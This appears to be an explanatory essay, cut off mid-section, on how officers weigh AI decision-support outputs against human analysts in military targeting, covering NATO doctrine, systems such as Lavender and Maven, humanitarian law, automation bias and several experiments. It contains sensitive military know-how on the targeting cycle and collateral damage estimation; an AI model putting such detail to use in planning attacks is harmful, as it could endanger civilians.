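# Trust in algorithmic and human judgement in military targeting

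## How an algorithm's recommendation reaches the officer who decides

Military targeting is the process of choosing which people, places and equipment to attack and what to attack them with. The officer who approves an attack seldom sees the target first-hand, and relies on a file that other people have built from photographs, intercepted calls, informants' reports and maps. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades. In the past ten years or so, armed forces have also begun to use it for judgements that analysts used to make, such as whether a shape in an image is a rocket launcher or whether a phone's owner belongs to an armed group. The officer then has to decide how much weight to give the software's judgements, how much to give those of soldiers and analysts, and what to do when the two conflict.

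A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends a conclusion or an action, which a person may accept or reject. A human analyst, who is a soldier or intelligence officer, makes the same kind of recommendation using their own judgement. Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same answer, and anyone can check it by hand. Newer systems use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large collections of data, and their users often cannot follow how the system gets from input to output. Most of the argument about trust concerns these newer systems.

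Decision-support systems inform a person's decision to attack, whereas autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no further human step. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Whether a decision-support system's mistake causes harm therefore depends a good deal on the people between the software and the weapon, and on what each of them can check.

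### From raw data to an approved attack

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop targets, planners work out which weapons or other means would suit, the commander decides, units carry out the attack, and the staff assess what it achieved. Other forces divide the cycle differently, and in practice the phases overlap and repeat, but a recommendation passes through people in much the same roles.

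The process starts with collection. Satellites, drones, phone intercepts and informants produce more material than analysts can read, so software is first used here. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a modern decision-support system. The first is to take in data of every kind, from sensor reports to social media feeds, and combine them in one constantly updated store. This step narrows the officer's choices before anything has been recommended, because information that is missing or misfiled is unlikely to turn up later, either as a target or as a reason to hold fire. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) criticises debates about keeping a human "in the loop" for looking mostly at the end of the process and neglecting this early stage.

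Next, an analyst or a program picks out a possible target. An analyst may notice aerials and guards at a villa. A program may flag a man because his movements and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion.

When an algorithm flags a possible target, NATO's standards still require an analyst to establish what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. The intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the evidence. Either can send the file back. Rejecting a flag is least disruptive at this stage, because no aircraft is waiting, but it requires evidence that did not come from the software. An analyst who only rechecks the data that produced the flag will tend to repeat the software's error. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General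 on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when several systems feed one decision, an error in the first can cascade through all the others.

The candidate then goes before a validation board. The task force commander or a delegate chairs it, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the sources are credible, and whether an attack would comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. It can put the target on the list of valid targets, or on a restricted list with conditions on when or how to attack it. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a no-strike list. The legal adviser cannot veto a target, because the commander bears the responsibility. But the adviser can demand more intelligence, and NATO requires the staff to keep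 formal records of the advice and the decision, which makes it awkward to dismiss an objection.

Once the board has accepted a target, planners choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. NATO uses the American method, in which certified analysts start with the target's surroundings and then vary the weapon, method and hour of attack to reduce the expected harm. In *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2018), a set of slides on the process, the first four levels of the estimate correspond to rings around the target, from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4, and level 5 requires an estimate of casualties. One specimen entry is for a headquarters whose loss would weaken a force that was attacking civilians in Tripoli. It lists a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, at level 5, with two casualty figures, D:250 and N:12, evidently for day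 and night, and permits an attack only at night. The next entry, for a barracks, lists the same bomb but reaches only level 2.

Some states have computerised the casualty estimate. The ICRC notes that their commanders use the result as one source of information among others. NATO likewise treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. The alliance's political council sets a ceiling on collateral damage for each operation, and a target whose expected damage exceeds an officer's limit goes to a more senior officer. Even within the limit, the officer must judge whether the harm would be excessive for the particular target, and may cancel the attack. Governments that contribute forces can also apply their own limits.

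After an attack is approved, the people who carry it out still have to positively identify the target, and should cancel or suspend the attack if they find that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's list of functions for software also includes automating steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending the message that assigns a target to a unit. This saves time, but it may also remove a point at which somebody would have read the order through.

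The process described so far is deliberate targeting, where staff may have days or weeks. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, typically within a 24-hour period, and commanders may accept more risk for the most urgent ones. The same checks apply, but each person has less time to make them, so the concern that the human decision becomes a formality is most serious here. Blanchard and Bruun argue that an operator who passively approves whatever appears on the screen turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in all but name.

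### What the officer sees on the screen

To study trust, it is more useful to classify these systems' outputs by form than by function, because the form largely determines how a person could check them. Researchers usually classify them by function, according to whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen, or recommend an action.

Sometimes the output is a label on a video image. Computer vision software classifies what a camera has recorded and marks, for example, a vehicle as a tank. Athena AI, an Australian system, labels objects in images from drones and other cameras in this way. If the picture is clear, an officer or analyst can check the label against it, often in seconds. The label covers only what is visible, so it may correctly indicate that a man is carrying a rifle but not whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals.

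A score for a person is much harder to check. Lavender, an Israeli system, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to press reports. The evidence for such a score is a pattern across many pieces of data, such as where a phone goes and whom its owner calls. A photograph can't show membership, so a reviewer who wants to test the score needs some other source, perhaps an informant or an intercepted conversation. A human also has to set the score above which someone counts as a suspect, because that threshold depends on how many mistakes the commander will tolerate.

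The third form is a ranked list of targets or plans. One example is Maven Smart System, an American platform that combines many data feeds to help staffs find targets and organise attacks on them, though it also uses computer vision. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an output for an officer who directs a corps's artillery and missiles. It lists likely threats, gives each a priority, and suggests which friendly units could best engage them. Such a ranking mixes factual claims, such as where a launcher is, with preferences. Whether the launcher matters more than a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The officer can question the order of the list but cannot easily notice what is missing from it.

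A label may also be used to calculate a score, and the score may determine an entry's place on the list. The officer then sees a row of tidy entries, and the doubtful image behind one of them may be several screens away.

### What the law requires

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, anyone who plans or decides on an attack has three main duties. Putting something on a target list does not fulfil them. NATO warns its staffs that calling something a "target" does not mean that attacking it would be lawful.

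Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite advantage at the time. When there is doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian, and a house or school is presumed to be a civilian object. The law does not express this doubt as a percentage. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty", and an officer who sees a score of 0.8 on the screen has to decide whether it meets that standard.

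Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the officer could reasonably expect beforehand. In the case of the headquarters in Tripoli, a program might supply the figure of 12. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and NATO leaves the commander to judge whether 12 is excessive.

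Precautions in attack are the practical steps that support the other two. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. The night-only condition on the headquarters is a precaution. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. An officer who acts on a software flag without checking an available drone feed has probably not done everything feasible. But NATO also holds officers to the facts they should reasonably have obtained, so an officer who ignores a reliable tool that is available might also be at fault.

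The ICRC says these duties bind the people who use a system, and that the system cannot comply with the law for them. It accepts that commanders may use such tools and that careful use may spare civilians. It objects when an officer launches an attack solely on a system's output and so becomes a "human rubber stamp". The law is less definite between these two cases. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that officers may rely on machines for part of their legal assessment and that there is a limit to this reliance, but where the limit lies remains open. They ask, for example, whether advice in the form of probabilities weakens duties that require a judgement about one particular attack.

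### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting them wrong

Trust is a person's belief that a source of advice will prove right or do its job, and reliance is acting on the advice. The two often go together, but an officer may follow a system without trusting it because of an order or because only ninety seconds remain to decide. Another officer may trust the system fully and still hold back because the rules of engagement require a second source. Records of officers' actions are therefore weak evidence of whether they trusted the system.

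Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe its two usual forms in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks an ambulance beside the target because the software drew no box around it. The idea goes back to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated aids as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. Stress appears to make the bias worse, which matters in a headquarters under attack.

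Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people discount a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, or more than they would discount the same advice from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after they found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. Behaviour can fit one part of this definition and not the other. An experimenter can test for the second part by giving two groups identical advice, telling one that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from an analyst. If the first group follows the advice less, that looks like aversion, but it might be sensible if the participants have good reason to think that algorithms do worse at the task.

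Calibrated trust rises and falls with the source's reliability in the current conditions. John Lee and Katrina See made this the goal in an influential 2004 review, arguing that designers should seek appropriate reliance on automation rather than simply more reliance.

How much an officer should rely on a system depends on how well it performs in the conditions at hand. Suppose that a system labels vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 over open desert but only 60 times in 100 under trees, while a human analyst manages 80 in both. An officer with nothing else to go on should follow the system in the desert and the analyst under trees. Someone who saw only the decisions made under trees might mistake this for aversion to the system, while someone who saw only the desert decisions might mistake it for automation bias. Even accepting one of the system's five wrong labels in the desert is not necessarily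 a sign of bias, though it would be if the officer had a patrol's report that contradicted the label and never opened it.

A person who lacks one failing does not necessarily have the other. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that a person without automation bias may simply be using the system well. Even well-placed trust in a label does not by itself justify an attack. If 95 in 100 labels are correct, one in twenty is still wrong, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target applies to all twenty.

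The share of recommendations that a headquarters accepts cannot show whether its officers trust the system too much or too little. Officers might accept nine in ten because they checked each file and found most of them sound, or because they checked none. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how often the system was right in those conditions, and what else the officers could have looked at before they agreed.

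## Three views on whom an officer should trust

In April 2024 the Guardian quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had used Lavender, an AI system, to find targets in Gaza. He said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he said, and so had he. He said the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier".

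He is one anonymous source. Ynetnews reports that six officers gave interviews, and Fortune (2024) reports that the Israeli magazine +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the many articles that repeat his remark go back to a single set of interviews. The Israeli military denies many of the officers' claims. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's statement that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The officer's testimony therefore can't establish how well Lavender worked, but he states frankly a view that officials tend to put more carefully.

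Hardly anyone in this debate proposes to take the final decision away from officers. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the rule that only a commander can decide to use force as a foundational principle of the Israeli military. The dispute is about what the commander should believe when the software's output conflicts with the soldiers' judgement. Some people would trust the software, some would put a human's own assessment first, and others would trust whichever source has done better in tests.

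### Trust the algorithm over the soldier

The officer compared Lavender with the people who would otherwise have picked the targets, in the state they were in that autumn. He did not call it accurate. The comparison is fair because a commander has to take advice from the soldiers available, not from an ideal analyst. The officer made two arguments, one about emotion and one about consistency, and other supporters of algorithms add a third about data. People often treat the three as one argument, although each holds in different circumstances.

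The argument about emotion resembles the reason a judge steps aside from the trial of a man accused of killing her friend. A colleague can take over from the judge. If the officer is right that everyone around him was bereaved, his unit had no such colleague, and the nearest substitute was a program whose score for a phone's movements didn't depend on who had died the day before. Fear, like grief, can distort judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

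But software keeps emotion out of only the step it performs. People still choose the data, set the threshold for suspicion, and decide how many civilian deaths to accept, and anger can lead them to lower that threshold. In Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, another source recalls constant pressure to supply more targets, from superiors who "really shouted at us".

Consistency is a separate merit, because calm people also disagree. Suppose two rested analysts go through the same hundred files, and one finds 20 fighters while the other finds 35. Whether at least fifteen men survive then depends on which analyst reads their files. A program with a fixed threshold applies one rule to all hundred. A commander who thinks the rule is too loose can tighten it for every file at once, but changing how two people judge is much harder. The Israeli officer seems to have had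 something like this in mind when, in a longer version of his testimony printed in The Herald, he credited the statistical approach with holding people to "a certain norm and standard".

A rule can also be consistently wrong. According to The Herald, Lavender flagged former members of Hamas and people who helped the group without a salary, and another of +972's sources called such features inaccurate. If an analyst is mistaken about who counts as a member, the error affects only the files he handles, but the same mistake in a program affects everyone it scores.

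The argument about data is the one senior officers have made in public. In 2021 a "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book on human-machine teams. A +972 report, reposted as the Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Lavender’*, identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. He wanted a machine that could process enough data to generate thousands of potential targets, removing what he called a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them.

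More data could make the judgements better as well as more numerous. The evidence that a man belongs to an armed group may be scattered through years of phone records that mean little individually. A program can use all of them, whereas an analyst has time to read only a sample. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026), which examines who is legally accountable for AI targeting, grants that software can combine surveillance and intercepts faster than any human could, which in theory would make target identification and damage estimates more precise. The ICRC is wary of these systems but suggests that armed forces could build some to track where civilians are and to recognise protective emblems.

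The Israeli military made a similar claim for Gospel, another of its systems, saying that it had helped to identify enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported this claim along with critics' view that the system was unproven, and noted that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in the first ten weeks of the war. That number is evidence of speed, but supporting the claim about casualties would require knowing how many civilians would have died if analysts had chosen the targets, including the effect of their choosing fewer targets because they work more slowly.

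An officer could accept any one of these arguments without the others. The argument about emotion is weak when the analyst is calm and a thousand kilometres from the war. Data gives software little advantage when the only evidence is one clear photograph, or when the suspect has never carried a phone. Consistency matters most when dozens of people share the work. All three are reasons to expect an algorithm to be right more often than a soldier, but none of them measures whether it is.

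### Keep human judgement first

Most people who put human judgement first do not want to ban the software. The ICRC objects to rubber-stamping, not to the tools themselves. It wants forces to ask at the outset whether such a tool suits the task, and it wants screens that let users challenge what they are shown. Article 36, which campaigns on the law of weapons, is stricter. It wants rules that would stop anyone from basing a decision to kill mainly on an AI system's output, and a right for people to refuse the use of their personal data in these systems.

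One reason for this order is that legal judgements about targets depend on context and intention. Suppose a man visits a militia commander's house every Thursday. He may be a courier, a doctor or the commander's brother, and the phone records look the same in each case. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that such judgements rest on circumstances that algorithms handle badly, and that users cannot easily see when an algorithm has done so. They also expect the category of possible targets to grow. Once "anomalous" movement counts as evidence, a vehicle can become a possible target because its driver did something unusual.

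Dorsey and Moffett add that AI systems mimic language or supply probabilities without understanding the surroundings. This argument is risky to rely on because language models have improved so fast. A better reason to trust a person is that the deciding fact may be missing from the data. Analysing a phone's movements won't reveal that the Thursday visitor carries insulin, but somebody who knows the street might know it or could find out. The person has this advantage only if they have access to more than the program's data.

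In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who now studies military technology, makes a different version of the argument by separating prediction from judgement. He says AI improves prediction, meaning the generation of new data from existing data. People still have to decide what to predict and what to do with the result, because they have values and commitments, which the software lacks. He concludes that more military AI makes humans more important in war. On this view, an officer could trust the casualty estimate for the Tripoli headquarters completely and still have to decide whether to attack.

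The second reason for putting human judgement first is that reviewers may stop reviewing, even though a conscientious one could supply missing context. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, draws on the history of air defence systems, which armed forces began to automate in the 1960s because crews could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles. Automation turned the operators from active controllers into supervisors. They had little to do for long stretches, and then perhaps a couple of seconds to approve an attack by a system they did not fully understand.

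Bode counts these conditions among the factors in the loss of three airliners, including Iran Air Flight 655, and in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues cite Flight 655 as a case of people rejecting good advice from a machine, while Bode says their role left them badly placed to judge the machine's output. Both may be right. Bode also argues that decades of such practice have shaped what states regard as enough human control, largely without public discussion.

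An air defence crew has seconds to decide because a missile may be on its way, but an officer reviewing a building on a target list may have days. If the officer's review deteriorates too, something other than haste must be the cause. Weirich (2024), in *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority*, suggests that the cause is how neatly the information is presented. She borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that a clear, quantified message makes people feel they have understood, and so removes their motive to inquire further. She treats one officer's remark that the machine "made it easier" as a symptom of this. In her view, ease separates people from what they are doing and dulls the conscience. Another officer, quoted by Arab News, said that he had added nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval".

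Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, base a legal argument on the same war. They conclude that decision-support software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences, and they reject the usual description of it as a mere aid. Their case study covers Israel's reported use of such systems, so its factual claims depend on the accuracy of those reports.

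The last reason would apply even if the software never made a mistake. The ICRC holds that the law requires individuals to decide whether an attack is lawful and to remain accountable for the decision. Weirich makes a related moral argument that a computer is not an agent, so an officer who leaves the judgement to it has handed responsibility to something that cannot bear it. The people who built the system, set its limits and chose to use it can still be blamed, but they are harder to identify. On this view, a dead man's family should be able to find a person who looked at the evidence about him, concluded that he was a lawful target, and can explain why.

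### Let trust follow tested reliability

When an F/A-18 fighter takes off by catapult from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, pilots should try to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. The example comes from *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025). Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the computer is more trustworthy in this task than even elite pilots, though the pilot remains responsible for the aircraft.

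Kahn and her co-authors, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, argue for "justified confidence" rather than general trust in computers. The term means the same as calibrated trust and applies to human advisers as well. In their experiment, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were more willing to change their answer when told that an adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm made little difference.

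Under this rule, the Israeli officer would judge Lavender and the bereaved soldier by their track records, not by the machine's coldness or the soldier's humanity. He would check how many of Lavender's earlier flags an independent source had confirmed, in the same part of Gaza and in recent weeks. He would check the same record for the soldier, including whether his error rate had changed since his friend died. If it had not, the grief would be no reason to discount his advice.

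Kahn mainly disputes the belief that a human in the loop makes military AI safe, which she thinks gives false security. Putting a person in front of a machine does not remove the risk of error, and the extra task may overload someone already under stress. Armed forces have not usually demanded direct human control of their tools either. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. Laser guidance later let operators mark a target with a beam, and by the late 1990s they could enter coordinates and leave the steering to a guidance kit. Each device took over work that people had done. Kahn hopes that AI will take over more of the technical detail and leave officers more time for larger decisions, such as whether an attack complies with the law.

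She and her co-authors also answer Dorsey and Bo. They treat an operator's passive acceptance of an algorithm's output as human error, and therefore as something training can reduce. They make an exception when a force's own procedures tell operators to follow the output without thinking, in which case they blame the commanders who wrote the procedures. Kahn thinks responsibility can be handled just as practically. Armed forces already have rules about who answers when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes, and she expects them to write more for accidents with autonomous systems. Armed forces also have more control over their users than most companies do, through training, doctrine and testing.

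The carrier example is a favourable one, however, because a catapult launch succeeds or fails within seconds and the Navy has watched a great many of them. After an air strike, nobody may ever establish whether the dead man was a fighter, so a force can use a system many times without learning how often it is right. Opponents also change their behaviour. If a system has learned to recognise rocket crews by their trucks and the crews switch to bread vans, last month's test no longer shows how well it works. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose value once a conflict begins. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than they test them, that AI is hard to test by traditional methods, and that in practice the systems are being tested on the battlefield.

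A system's good record can make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system be right two hundred times has good reason to trust it, but may also be the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

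The ICRC also asks for rigorous testing, in conditions that include enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, with new tests whenever a system or its purpose changes. But it holds that even a well-tested system can only support the officer's own finding, not replace it. Kahn would presumably agree as a matter of law, but her reasoning would let an officer check a proven system lightly and spend the time on something else. The ICRC's position would give the officer less freedom to do so.

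### Where the views part

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. The fear that officers will rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations is a prediction about behaviour, and Shereshevsky (2026) complains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical scholars often assume it without evidence. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. If officers generally behave like this, blind deference is less of a danger than Dorsey and Bo suppose, and commanders who favour algorithms have the opposite problem of persuading others to heed the algorithms' advice. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

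It is a question of fact, too, whether the algorithm or the analyst makes fewer mistakes, and which kinds each makes, when both judge the same people from the same evidence. The effect of emotion is also a factual question, since it might make a soldier see fighters everywhere or hold back at the sight of a child. Supporters of tested reliability must also defend their prediction that officers can learn to adjust their trust when a system gets worse during a war.

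It is also unclear how much of the harm depends on trust. Lindsay thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably contributed more than automation bias to excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. If commanders permit attacks on weak evidence or accept many civilian deaths for each fighter, switching between human and algorithmic advisers may save few people.

Shereshevsky, in work with the lawyer Yuval Shany, raises the possibility that faster targeting software could increase destruction even if every recommendation were correct and every officer's trust well placed. He imagines a traditional process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. The law does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back partly because they could not attack everything. Faster software removes that limit. Shereshevsky and Shany consider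 stricter rules for attacks that use such software, including a presumption that an attack is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit. Shereshevsky says this part of his argument is theoretical.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose years of careful testing showed that officers who followed an algorithm mistakenly killed fewer civilians than officers who relied on their own judgement. Anyone who trusts the algorithm for its results, or who thinks trust should depend on testing, should then tell officers to follow it. Article 36 would still object, because it does not want a machine's output to be the primary basis for killing a person, and the ICRC would still require a human finding in each case. Whether this position is defensible depends on whether human judgement matters in itself or only as a means of avoiding wrongful deaths, and anyone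 who thinks it matters in itself has to say how many additional deaths they would accept to preserve it.

Judging reliability also involves a choice of values. Suppose a system misjudges 10 people in 100, labelling eight civilians as fighters and missing two fighters, while an analyst misjudges 15, labelling three civilians as fighters and missing twelve fighters. The system makes fewer mistakes but puts more civilians in danger. Test results cannot establish which is the more reliable adviser until somebody has decided how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a fighter go. A soldier whose own unit will meet the missed fighters may decide differently from a civilian in the target area.

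People also disagree about what makes an officer accountable for a death. Kahn's comparison with ships and aircraft suggests that the rules need only name a responsible officer in advance. Weirich and the ICRC hold that the officer must also have made the judgement. An officer who approved a well-tested system's recommendation without examining it would meet only the first requirement.

Finally, most officers lack this evidence, and somebody has to choose what they should do without it. An officer at night might have a high score for a man from a system that nobody has tested in that city, and an analyst with no track record who doubts the score. The Israeli officer would probably lean towards the score, because the system's output isn't affected by grief for a lost friend. The ICRC would tell her to establish for herself whether the man is a lawful target, and to treat him as a civilian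 if she remains in doubt. Kahn's principle gives her little reason to trust either source, so she would look for a third. If she can wait, the ICRC's advice and Kahn's principle lead to the same action. If she can't wait because her own troops are under fire, she has to decide which mistake she is more willing to risk.

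## Experiments on whether soldiers follow or discount algorithmic advice

In an experiment, a researcher can present the same advice as coming from an algorithm or an analyst, control whether it is right, and count how many people follow it when it is wrong. Wartime records rarely show what an officer would have done if an algorithm's advice had come from an analyst, or whether the advice was right.

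Few researchers have tested with military personnel whether people follow or discount algorithmic advice, and the results of the main experiments seem at first to conflict. Israeli personnel who approved or refused strikes were less willing to act on a machine's information than on a human officer's. American cadets who identified aircraft treated the two sources much alike. Australian trainee officers decided whether to shoot a person on a screen, and the on-screen labels made no detectable difference to what they did.

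### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky ran the Israeli study with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, and they published it in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting, and 2,015 Israeli military personnel used the replica in two experiments. The researchers compared decisions based on the system's intelligence with decisions based on intelligence from human analysts. Their project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says participants might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient or prefer people because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable.

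Participants preferred people to algorithms, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. In the article's abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky adds that they found no evidence of automation bias.

It is harder to tell whether the participants were wrong to discount the machine's information, because the strikes were hypothetical and nobody can check whether they killed fighters.

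A preference for human information also does not rule out that people rely too much on both sources. Suppose 70 of 100 participants approve a strike based on an officer's information and 60 approve it based on a program's, when the file justifies approval by only 40. The researcher would record aversion to the program, even though too many people had followed it. The Israeli result still counts against the narrower and very common claim that soldiers give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine.

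The effect of collateral damage has several possible explanations. An officer approving a strike that will kill civilians may want another person to share the blame. He may doubt that the software has correctly counted the civilians nearby. Or he may want stronger evidence as the stakes rise, and regard a program's output as weaker evidence than a person's judgement. Better casualty estimates would help with doubts about the count but do little about the wish to share blame.

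The researchers also examined whether people judge the machine differently when they can see the basis for its recommendation. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the article's figures, describes strike scenarios in the second experiment that came with three points of source data. The preference for human analysts was weaker with this added detail. In the abstract, the researchers write that "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for an output, reduce aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Both could be accurate if the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero, though that would not prove it was zero. Neither the abstract nor his essay gives the size of the gap, so "reduced" is the safer description.

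This result may mean that the participants objected less to algorithms than to unexplained advice. People may assume that an intelligence officer could give reasons if asked, but not assume the same of a program. When both kinds of advice include reasons, the officer no longer has that advantage.

The gap might have closed because participants approved more of the system's strikes or because they approved fewer of the human analysts', and these have opposite consequences for people in the target area. The commenter took the figures to mean that people trusted AI more when they could see its inputs, but greater trust is an improvement only if the inputs are sound. If the screen shows that a man's phone called a known commander four times, the officer has a reason to believe the recommendation but still can't tell who was holding the phone. According to the abstract, the explanations led to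 more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging. To show that explanations help people catch errors, researchers would have to plant misleading source data and see who noticed.

Another commenter wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. This is a fair concern about any study of this kind, and perhaps more serious here, since few soldiers would want to look careless about civilian deaths. Attitudes unrelated to the software, including vengefulness towards the enemy, also affected approval.

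### Nine thousand civilians and a half-hidden aircraft

The American study grew out of an earlier experiment on the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

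After the participant answered, a "team member" offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. It was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being in training, and its opinion was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight experimental conditions. In a ninth, the team could not reach the participant, and the first answer stood. A computer assigned the experimental conditions at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the adviser's identity from the effect of its stated testing.

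Because the researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right, the well-tested advisers and the half-trained ones were both wrong about half the time. It was sensible for participants to consider how well an adviser had been tested, but doing so did not help them in this experiment.

Participants who received advice changed their answer in 23% of rounds. They had no general preference for human or algorithmic advice. They followed humans more often than algorithms when both were well tested, and algorithms more often when both were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an algorithm still in training to be better than an analyst at the same stage.

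The "curve" in the title relates people's prior knowledge of AI to how often they changed their answer on an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in one score. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. On this reading, complete novices avoid AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experts get the balance about right.

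The switching rates can't establish all of this, because a person who changes her answer a quarter of the time may not be relying too much on advice if her first answers were wrong. A separate analysis of accuracy is more persuasive. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice better, and their accuracy in doing so rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on people at the top of the knowledge scale.

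Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. The exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, which people followed about 24% of the time regardless of their practice scores. The most skilled participants were therefore somewhat more willing to follow advice from a well-tested human than from a well-tested algorithm, even though the researchers had described both in the same words.

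### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25.

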